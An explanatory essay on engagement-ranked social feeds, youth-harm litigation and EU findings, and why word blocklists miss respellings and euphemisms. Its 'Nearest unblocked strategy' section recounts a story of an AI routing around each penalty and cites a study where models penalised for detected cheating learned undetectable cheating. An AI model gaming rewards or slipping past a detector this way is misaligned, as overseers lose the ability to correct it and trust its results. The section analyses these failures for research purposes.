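Facebook's own researchers wrote that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts now did well, according to Hagey and Horwitz. One Polish party told Facebook that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, Merrill and Oremus reported.

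Facebook had started to cut the angry reaction's weight a year earlier. It lowered the weight from five points to four in 2018, and lowered all reactions to one and a half in the spring of 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised the love and sad reactions to two. Staff who wanted the cut had argued for years with colleagues who feared it would reduce engagement. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change.

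Facebook was less willing to change other parts of the formula. It removed a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but at first only for civic and health subjects. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal note saying that Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had introduced for its users' benefit.

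The evidence has gaps. The reporting on the cut to zero doesn't include the size of the reductions, and Facebook was changing much else in its feed in the weeks before the 2020 US election. The Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour. Most importantly, the improvements were reductions in content that the company considered bad, and the published accounts don't include users' own ratings of their feeds before and after. Meta has since experimented with such ratings. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, by outside researchers who worked with Meta's staff for two years, describes a version of Facebook's feed that responds to volunteers' feedback over several months.

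### Twitter's feed against its users' ratings

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) is an audit of Twitter that centres on users' ratings. Twitter's ranker at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but users might have chosen to follow emotional people. Milli and colleagues wanted to separate the ranker's effect from that choice.

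The researchers recruited 806 American adults through an online work platform in February 2023. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker had picked for each person and covered the page so that nobody could read them early. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The questions covered the emotions the author expressed and those the reader felt, whether a political tweet was hostile to the other side, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

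The table below shows how much the ranker's picks differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing effects measured on different scales. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
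| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for user value. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets, they liked the ranker's choices barely more than the newest tweets from accounts they followed, and they liked its political choices less. The overall difference was positive, but only 0.06 standard deviations. If behaviour is a good guide to what people want, a system trained on vast amounts of it should beat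 chronological order by more than that.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms keep whichever version brings people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The ranker seems to have favored emotional intensity, which helps explain why people came back to a feed that also made them angrier.

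Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by re-ranking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. A "yes" to seeing more such tweets scored 1, indifference scored 0 and "no" scored −1, and the ten highest scorers made up the feed. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than the engagement-ranked feed. But people mostly chose political tweets from their own side, and almost the whole drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by their opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed was much less hostile and did not have the extra tilt towards the reader's side.

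This exercise can't measure how much happier users would be with such a feed, because the researchers chose the tweets using the same ratings they would need to evaluate it. They also had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of which the engagement ranker had selected, whereas a platform could search thousands for a civil tweet from the other side.

The evidence for the main comparison is stronger. It covered 26 outcomes, and the significant results remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. GPT-4, a language model, also labelled the content of the same tweets, with broadly similar results. However, the participants were younger and leaned more towards the Democrats than Twitter users in general. The survey also required them to read every tweet, whereas people scrolling at home skip most of them. Users also follow accounts that the ranker has shown them,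 so the chronological feed doesn't reflect only their own choices.

X has since replaced the ranker that Milli and colleagues studied, so their numbers may not hold for today's feed. The Stanford-led study of X's newer feed found that it similarly treats outrage as interest, which suggests that the problem persisted after the model changed. The October 2026 announcement of a feed that relies less on likes, reposts and replies came more than three years after the audit, and no public evidence links the two.

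### Young people's feeds in court

Lawsuits and regulatory actions have produced the largest sums of money and some of the least clear evidence. Most of the cases concern whole apps, including notifications and endless scrolling, and only a few address how a ranker orders posts. The cases also differ considerably in legal status.

| Case | Outcome | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and Google, Los Angeles | Jury verdict for her, $6 million | Trial judge let it stand; Meta has appealed |
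| US states against Meta | Settlement of up to about $17 billion, August 2026 | No verdict and no admission of wrongdoing |
| Alabama against TikTok | Settlement of at least $100 million, September 2026 | Settled just before trial |
| European Commission on TikTok's design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 | Not final |
| European Commission on Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding, July 2026 | Not final |
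| European Commission on TikTok's "For You" feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | Not final |

Only the Los Angeles case reached a jury verdict. The plaintiff said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child, and the jury held both companies liable for harming her mental health. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. A verdict about one person's experience of two companies' products can't show how much of the harm came from ranking.

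The states' case against Meta dealt more directly with what the company optimised. Their 2023 lawsuit alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to exploit young users' vulnerabilities and maximise the time they spent there, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). At the trial, which opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental wellbeing. The parties settled for $17 billion on 26 August, after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend the company's record (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement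 Terms a Win for Kids*), and the judge approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

The terms mostly limit how much young people use the apps. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across the two platforms combined, with forced pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications during school. Like counts disappear. If competitors accept comparable terms, the daily limit drops to one hour. About 30% of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying a matching amount.

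The term that most directly affects ranking in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lets under-18s choose a non-personalised feed. Teenagers who don't choose it keep a ranked feed for up to two hours a day, with stronger controls on material about eating disorders and self-harm but no stated change in what the ranker maximises. TikTok's settlement in Alabama has the same option and similar time limits, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. The companies may have settled as much because of the risk of a trial as because of the strength of the evidence. The Meta deal leaves open thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), so more of that evidence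 may yet reach a jury.

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, has targeted ranking more directly. In its February finding against TikTok and its July finding against Meta, it treated the personalised recommender as an addictive feature, alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. The Commission wants Meta's recommender to be "less engagement-oriented", but Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the legal basis for that demand contestable.

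The November finding concerns the ranker itself, TikTok's "For You" feed, which recommends more of a type of video the more a person interacts with it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Officials' examples included "what I eat in a day" videos, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. One such video would probably do our recovering user little harm, but officials were worried about repeated exposure.

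A ranker that scores each post separately has trouble detecting harm that builds up over many similar videos. The hundredth video may be no worse than the first, and the user may be just as likely to finish it, so its score stays high even though it now does her much more harm than good. TikTok has a rule that spreads similar videos out, but the Commission considers it ineffective. The Commission also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "Not interested" button stops working after a while.

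For this finding, the Commission obtained internal TikTok documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. That is more evidence than most outside researchers get. But officials are keeping the specific tests secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so independent researchers can't check them. TikTok, which can examine the evidence, called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual revenue.

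TikTok may already have better evidence. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which showed that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death cannot show what the changes would have done, but comparing the whole control group with everyone else could show whether the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether less repetition helped people.

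The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. Its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. X's ranker would arguably comply already, depending on whether the Act counts pressing "Not interested" as an engagement signal.

### The claim that engagement ranking radicalises people

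Critics often go beyond these cases and argue that engagement ranking pushes people towards more extreme politics. If so, people with engagement-ranked feeds should, over time, develop more extreme views or become more hostile to the other side than similar people with a different feed. None of the evidence so far tests that. Milli and colleagues measured how readers felt just after each tweet, and those feelings may fade within hours.

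YouTube was for years the standard example. Commentators argued that its recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step to extremist channels. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues summarise, found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, which suggests they were already looking for such material. Recommendations may still have contributed, since a subscription may itself have started with one, but the findings make the step-by-step account hard to defend.

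The largest direct test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some consenting users a chronological feed for three months while others kept the ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

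Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how far apart people were on the issues, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics. A companion experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. With samples this large, a strong radicalising effect over three months should have shown up.

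Milli and colleagues point out that these experiments can't measure how ranking changes what people post, because users with a chronological feed were still reading posts written for a ranked one. If Polish parties turned negative to gain reach under Facebook's formula, for example, their negative posts appeared in both feeds. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argued in a letter to *Science* that Meta's emergency measures around the election had cut misinformation in the ranked feed, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with a temporarily cleaner version of the usual one.

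A more recent experiment on X complicates the null result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological to the ranked feed increased their engagement and moved them towards conservative positions on some subjects, including which policies matter most, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching users in the other direction had no comparable effect.

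The researchers traced this asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off. Meta's experiment only tested switching ranking off, and its users had already had ranked feeds for years. If ranking has its main effect early, and that effect persists through the accounts people follow, an experiment like this would miss it.

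Even so, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in party allegiance or in hostility towards the other side. It is also unclear whether engagement weights caused the shift they found, since X's ranked feed in 2023 combined those weights with many other design choices. Moving some opinions to the right over seven weeks is a real political effect that a platform's owner could exploit, but it falls well short of radicalisation.

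## Why does a list of known patterns miss new cases?

Users cannot change a ranking formula that works against them, so many keep lists of what they don't want to see. Our user's carefully written list still misses diet posts because she wants to remove a whole category of content, and the list can only hold words.

According to Mintlify's documentation of the code, X's filter splits posts and muted phrases into tokens (roughly, words) and looks for the muted sequence in each post. Muting "weight loss" removes posts with those two words in that order, but not "how I lost the weight", "down two dress sizes", or a video of somebody weighing almonds with the caption "my usual Tuesday". A person can recognise all of these as diet content from their meaning, but the filter only matches words.

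A *novel case* is an item the user would reject that matches nothing on her list. Some arise because people write about diets in ways she hasn't seen, and others because authors change their wording to get past filters. Each miss matters more because the ranker refills every slot the list empties, possibly with another diet post.

### Terms the list has not seen

Suppose that, before muting anything, our user looked through the last 200 diet posts in her feed and noted the term that identified each one. "Calories" came up dozens of times, but 30 terms came up only once. She then muted every term on her list. The list looks perfect because it would have caught all 200 posts, but she needs to know how many future posts it will catch.

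She can estimate this by testing the list on posts that played no part in making it. Hide one of the 200 posts, build the list from the other 199, and check whether it catches the hidden one. It fails only when the hidden post's term appeared nowhere else, which happens for exactly 30 of the 200 posts. About 15% of future diet posts should therefore get past her list. In general,

chance that the next item uses an unseen term ≈ number of terms seen once / number of observations

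This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), giving much of the credit to Alan Turing. Good wrote about animal species in a random sample but noted that the method also applies to vocabulary. It suits our user's problem because she can use it without knowing how many diet terms exist or how common each one is.

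With only 200 posts, the estimate is rough. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reports that its bias, the amount by which it is off on average, is at most one percentage point for 200 posts, but a single estimate can be off by more. *STADS* (2018), which uses the same statistics to judge how thoroughly software has been tested, cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1 divided by the sample size. That allows a typical error of up to seven points, so the true miss rate could well be 10% or 20%.

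Our user can keep adding terms as they appear, but each addition helps less. If 12 terms came up exactly twice, a lower bound that *STADS* borrows from ecology puts the number of unseen terms at about 30²/(2 × 12), or 37. Together those terms account for the missing 15% of diet posts, so the average one accounts for at most 0.4%. Muting "calories" may have raised her recall by ten or twenty points, but muting a typical unseen term would raise it by less than half a point, and she can mute it only after seeing a post that contains it.

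Long tails of rare words are normal. Shakespeare used 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them only once, and Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more. But his works total nearly 900,000 words, so the chance that one more word of Shakespeare would be new is under 2%. A list can lack half of a vocabulary and still cover almost everything people write, if whoever made it read enough. This is a good argument for shared lists, because a charity whose volunteers pool 20,000 diet posts should miss far less through ordinary novelty than one person with 200.

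The estimate assumes that the posts are independent random draws from an unchanging population. Feeds often show similar posts in runs, which makes a list look more complete than it is. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows why by analyzing sequences where each item depends on the one before. It calls the estimate inconsistent in this setting, meaning that a larger sample need not correct it. A feed that serves five celery-juice posts in a row behaves a little like a sequence that repeats its last term nine times out of ten and otherwise jumps to a random one of a million terms. In that sequence, at most about a tenth of the observations can be terms seen once, so the estimate stays at or below 10%, even though nearly all the million terms are still unseen after 200 observations.

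*Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in AI training, found that even for ordinary text, the estimate of novelty was too low overall, although it closely followed how novelty varied with frequency.

Topics also come and go. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett examined an archive of junk email from 2002 and found that "nigeria" and "lagos" surged in the eighteenth week, as scams about Nigerian bank accounts became popular. Before those scams spread, "nigeria" was not a strong sign of spam, so someone building a list from earlier messages would have had no reason to include it. Diet fashions presumably work the same way, so our user's 15% is more likely too low than too high.

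### Authors who change their wording

The Good–Turing estimate requires, as *STADS* notes, that sampling does not substantially alter the probabilities. That is reasonable for a survey of beetles, but people who learn that a filter covers a word can stop using it. If half of all diet posts start using words outside the list, the miss rate rises from 15% to 57.5%, because the list misses all of those posts and 15% of the rest. Our user's estimate stays at 15%, because it is based on her 200 old posts, which still contain 30 terms seen once.

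Email filters faced the problem of missing new cases early on. Fawcett describes how spammers first used predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which were easy to filter. When filters began to check the body of a message for words like "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or split the word with code that was invisible when the message was displayed. Some filters then removed the stray punctuation and counted it as extra evidence of spam. Spammers also added ordinary English words to confuse filters that assessed the whole text.

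Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this kind of contest into a game. The filter's designer publishes a rule f, which gives each post +1 if it accepts the post and −1 if it rejects it. The author starts with a post x and can change it to y at a cost c(x, y). The author's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2, the difference between +1 and −1. An author with a rejected post therefore looks for the cheapest accepted version and switches to it if the change costs less than 2. Take someone with a keto recipe whose caption a filter rejects, and some invented costs:

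| What the author posts | Cost | Payoff if "keto" is on the list | Payoff if "k3to" is too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe captioned "keto" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Same recipe captioned "k3to" | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Same recipe captioned "low-carb" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A soup recipe with no diet angle | 3 | −2 | −2 |

The author moves to "k3to", a *variant*, which is a respelling or substitute that means the same thing to readers. Once the list covers that, the author moves to "low-carb". Each addition makes the author work a little harder, but the recipe stays the same. The list stops this author only when the easiest remaining variant takes an effort of at least 2. Even then, the author leaves the rejected post as it is instead of switching to soup.

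A designer who foresees these moves can sometimes do better. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a near-optimal rule when the effort needed to change what the rule measures has a fairly simple structure. Such a rule sets the bar high enough that most people who shouldn't pass would find it too much effort to reach. They also proved that without restrictions on that structure, finding such a rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This helps little with a list of words, because respelling a word takes almost no effort. Some patterns are harder to change. Removing a link to malicious software from a spam message defeats the purpose of sending it, and an author with 100,000 followers can't easily replace a blocked account. Lists of accounts and links should therefore hold up better against adaptation than lists of words.

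Most diet authors have no reason to evade our user's list in particular. They can't see it, and keeping one viewer isn't worth retyping a caption. They do have good reason to evade a platform-wide filter or a shared list with many subscribers, and the variants they invent to do so also get past her list. Platforms can keep their filters secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. An author whose posts lose most of their viewers whenever they mention "keto" will probably guess why. Secrecy can also mislead the designer. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) warns against hiding a rule but designing it as if people knew exactly what it was.

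Adaptation can make a post less harmful if the filter measures the right thing. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, treat a post as a point in space, and assume its author gains by moving it in the direction of a harmful trend but pays for departing from what they meant to say. In one dimension, with x as the sincere post, z as the published one, e as the pull of the trend and c as the cost of changing it,

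payoff = e × z − c × (z − x)²

Let z measure how extreme the diet advice is. Without a filter, the author's payoff is highest at z = x + e/(2c), so with x = 2, e = 4 and c = 0.5, the author would publish at 6. If a filter removes everything above 5, the author's best choice is 5, the allowed value closest to 6. The filter makes the post milder, but the post is still as extreme as the filter allows.

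Ahmadi and colleagues count this as a benefit. They prove that, in their model, if a writer's sincere posts are acceptable, a filter never pulls the writer further from what they meant to say. The benefit depends on the filter measuring how extreme the advice is. A word list checks only spelling, so the smallest change that gets a post past it leaves the advice just as extreme.

The timing of updates also matters. Most such models assume that the designer moves first and authors respond at once. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) considers designers who respond faster than the people they classify, so that those people effectively move first, and describes settings where both sides prefer this order. Volunteers who add variants to a shared list every day might respond faster than authors do, but our user, who edits her own list after a bad evening, does not.

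These models predict how authors will try to evade a list, but they're poor at predicting how many will try. In the earliest of them, which Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, the adversary makes the easiest change that flips the filter's decision, and the filter's designer works out that change in advance. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) objects that this requires each side to know the other's incentives and methods, which is unrealistic in security. Finding out how often authors get past lists in practice requires measurement.

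### What fills the empty slot

A list's recall is measured over the whole candidate pool, but our user sees only the posts that reach her feed. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 posts, 100 of them about diets, and the feed has ten slots. Her list has a recall of 85%, so it removes 85 diet posts and misses 15.

If the ranker puts all 100 diet posts above everything else, her ten-slot feed contains only diet posts before she applies the list. Afterwards, the ten highest-ranked of the 15 remaining diet posts fill the feed, so she still sees only diet content and could reasonably conclude that muting words does nothing.

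If the diet posts are instead spread evenly through the ranking, an average of one slot in ten holds a diet post before she applies the list. Afterwards, only 15 of the remaining 915 posts are about diets, and the average falls to 0.16, a cut of about 84%. (It falls just short of 85% because some of the replacements are diet posts too.)

| Recall of the list | Diet posts in ten slots if they outrank everything | Diet posts in ten slots if spread evenly |
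|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.53 |
| 85% | 10 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 |

When diet posts outrank everything else, the feed doesn't change until the blocklist lets through fewer than ten of them, which takes a recall above 90%. A user who raises her list's recall from 50% to 90% sees no improvement, and may well give up just before the list starts to work.

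If a platform's ranker scores each post independently, as X's does, filtering before scoring has the same effect as filtering after it. Either way, the list doesn't change the objective that put diet posts at the top.

Most feeds presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. Our user's feed is likely to be near the bad one, because she has watched so many eating videos. A diet video probably appeals to her about as much whether or not its caption contains a muted word, so the ranker gives the posts her list misses about the same scores as the posts it removes.

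A list may work better for other people. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of data from 7,601 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou who had reported at least one video or asked not to see it recommended. These users watched about as much of the videos they rejected as of the ones they didn't. A ranker that sorted by watch time would therefore spread the rejected videos fairly evenly through the ranking, and a list would do almost as much good as its recall suggests. But the data did not include the app's ranking scores, and the result is an average over thousands of people with different dislikes, so it could hide people like our user, who finishes the videos she wants gone.

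Raising the minimum score for posts would not solve the problem. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, one unwanted video has a score of 5 and three others have a score of 1. Any minimum high enough to remove the unwanted video also removes the other three, leaving the feed empty.

Whether a diversity rule breaks up a feed full of diet posts depends on what it counts as similar. X's discount for repeated authors changes nothing if the 15 surviving diet posts come from 15 authors. In 2021, TikTok said it wouldn't recommend two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound, but diet videos by different people with different sounds satisfy that rule. It also said it was testing ways to avoid series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting. Grover and Wang, who led product teams at TikTok, later described limits on some content that may affect viewers if seen repeatedly,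 including extreme exercise and dieting.

A topic limit has a much larger effect than an author limit. If the platform allows at most two diet posts in every ten slots, our user's feed drops from ten diet posts to two. The list then reduces that number further only if fewer than two posts get past it, which requires a recall above 98%. A rule that forbids two diet posts in a row would still allow five in ten. Both rules also require the platform to recognise a diet post, so if it uses a list of words to do this, the limit will miss the same 15 posts. The European Commission considers TikTok's own spacing rule ineffective, which suggests that such rules are hard to get right.

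### Nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a wiki article on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, illustrates a similar problem with a story about programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. The AI tells jokes and files documents until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for giving people heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it starts planning research into a new one. They penalise forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin voluntarily.

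The AI maximises a utility function U₁, but its best available option, X₁, is bad. The programmers add a penalty P₁, so the AI now maximises U₂ = U₁ + P₁, and its new best option looks harmless. Later, as the AI becomes able to consider more options, the best one under U₂ becomes X₂, which is very similar to X₁ but changed just enough to avoid P₁. The *nearest unblocked strategy* is the permitted option most similar to a forbidden one. It tends to score well because the penalty rules out X₁ but leaves in place whatever made X₁ score well.

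A ranker doesn't plan, and nothing in X's published formula represents a user's blocklist as an obstacle to get around. Arbital's argument still applies, because it covers both an AI that chooses actions for their consequences and any other search that, when one option is blocked, may find a similar one that meets the same criterion. Sorting a few thousand posts by score is such a search. If a removed diet post scored 0.55 because our user was likely to finish it, another diet post she is equally likely to finish scores about the same and takes its place.

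The argument also requires that there be too many similar options for anyone to list, and that the designers be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the first condition, because someone can check every square and confirm that none works almost like the centre. Diet content clearly meets it. Arbital compares this kind of case to the word "poisonous", which is simple for a person to use but covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. Feeds also meet the second condition, because engagement is only a proxy for user value.

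The analogy between the AI in the story and a ranker is imperfect. The AI makes the smallest change that avoids the penalty, while a ranker simply takes the post with the next-highest score, which might be the one about the friend's hike. The replacement resembles the blocked post only if diet posts have similar scores, as they do when they outrank everything else. If diet posts are evenly spread through the ranking, the replacement is usually harmless and the analogy fails. A ranker also doesn't invent posts. Authors supply the new ones, and some make exactly the small changes that the story describes, so a feed with adapting authors is closer to the story than a ranker alone.

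Systems that learn under a penalty provide stronger evidence. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train AI models on tasks where they could also earn the reward by cheating. A detector caught some kinds of cheating but not others. When the training penalised the cheating that the detector caught, the models ended up cheating at a high rate in ways it couldn't catch.

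X's muted words apparently don't train the ranker, so they aren't a penalty of this kind, but they may still have a weaker effect. Our user can only watch diet posts that her list misses, and each one she finishes becomes part of her history, so the ranker may come to favour posts like these. This is an inference from X's design, and testing it would require the company's own data.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed with the argument in a comment on the Arbital article. But he thought people were unlikely to build systems that maximise something and rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach looked "totally doomed". He was writing about advanced AI, but people often build feeds with much the same structure, which rank by engagement and then remove whatever is on a blocklist.

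Arbital recommends confining an AI to options that people have approved, which is the opposite of a blocklist. De Toni and colleagues tested a partial version for video recommendations. To keep the share of unwanted videos below a chosen limit, their method removes risky candidates and fills the gaps with videos that the user has already seen and not reported. At first, the share exceeded the limit because people reported some of the videos on second viewing. The method worked when the researchers reused only videos that the person had watched for at least some time. So even a list of approved items needed a further filter, and a feed that relies heavily on such a list will repeat itself.

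Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested that a system might learn the general rule from the patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after further patches it breaks a black one. The robot could infer from these prohibitions that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong left open whether a system could infer very different restrictions in this way, such as not imprisoning children. But Arbital argues that a set of examples chosen by people is unlikely to cover everything they care about.

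Armstrong's idea seems more promising for a feed than for an AI that can act freely in the world, because the general rule behind a user's list is often easy to guess. Anyone who read "diet", "calories", "keto" and "weight loss" on our user's list would know what she was trying to avoid, and a language model could probably infer it too. It might also overgeneralise and remove posts about recovering from an eating disorder, which she may want to read. But a system can only generalise from a list if it learns from it, and X's system apparently doesn't.

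## How much do blocklists miss in practice, and where do they work?

Our user's estimated miss rate of 15% is based on invented posts and on the assumption that authors don't react to her list. Authors did react in a well-documented case where a platform restricted particular words related to eating disorders.

### Instagram's restricted hashtags

In 2012, Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders. Some no longer appeared in search results, and others carried warnings and links to help, but people could still add any of them to a post. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues later examined 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder posts from 2011 to 2014. *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, Georgia Tech's summary of their 2016 study, reports that people largely stopped using the restricted tags and switched to near-identical respellings. The 17 restricted tags produced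 672 variants, or about 40 each, and one tag alone had 107. Variants drew 15–30% more likes and comments than the originals. Posts with variants also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

The study can't support the university headline's further claim that banning words makes things worse. Nobody knows what the same people would have posted without the restrictions, and those who used variants may have been more committed or better connected to begin with. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the data, controlling for who wrote each post and how many hashtags it had. They then found no significant independent association between using a variant and the likes or comments a post received. Respellings further from the original were associated with slightly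 more likes, but not more comments. Much of the 15–30% gap is therefore probably due to who used the variants and how many tags they added.

Stewart and colleagues counted the single-character changes between each variant and its original, so "k3to" is one change from "keto". Variants became more common over time, especially those three or four changes away. People in their first ten weeks of posting drove much of this growth. They gradually returned to standard spellings as they stayed longer, while new arrivals brought in more variants. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove they belonged, or may have been banned users returning to Instagram with new accounts. Anyone keeping a list of this community's vocabulary would have had to keep updating it.

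A comparison with Twitter, which did not restrict these tags, makes it more likely that Instagram's action caused the growth. The share of Instagram posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the restrictions than before, while the share on Twitter did not change significantly. Over the whole period, 51.9% of the Instagram posts had a variant, compared with 15.0% of the tweets. Only 23 of the 608 tweets with a variant used one that was more than one change away from the original tag. But the Twitter sample was small (4,043 tweets) and began only three months before the restrictions, so it provides little evidence of the earlier trend. The two platforms also had somewhat different users.

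The Instagram data don't give a firm miss rate for a list of the 17 original tags, because two published figures can't both be right. Stewart and colleagues report that 51% of the posts had a variant and none of the originals, which would mean the list missed about half. But Chancellor and colleagues' 2016 counts appear to put one of the originals, "ana", on about two thirds of the same posts, which would mean it missed at most a third. The researchers also collected only posts with at least one of the 689 tags they were studying. The list would also have missed posts on the same subject with none of those tags, but these aren't in the data.

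Some of the variants also look more like ordinary language than evasion. The most common variants one change away from an original tag include "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", which are other forms of words on the list. Several of the most common distant variants only add a number to the end of an original tag. A user's whole-word filter would miss all of these, even if no author was trying to evade it. A filter that ignored word endings and trailing digits would catch many of them without anyone having to list them.

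### Euphemisms meant for someone else's filter

The people who respelled those hashtags were responding to Instagram, and probably few of them thought about readers who mute words, but their respellings also get past personal mute lists. So do substitutes that look nothing like the original word. On TikTok and elsewhere, many people write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" because they expect the platform to suppress posts that use the normal words. Someone who muted "suicide" after a bereavement will then see posts about it from people who would have used the plain word if they had felt free to.

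Euphemisms like this are harder to anticipate than respellings. Software can generate likely misspellings of "suicide", but no spelling rule turns it into "unalive". Stewart and colleagues found their 672 variants by searching for tags that resembled the originals, so their count excludes such words and probably understates how much the community's vocabulary changed.

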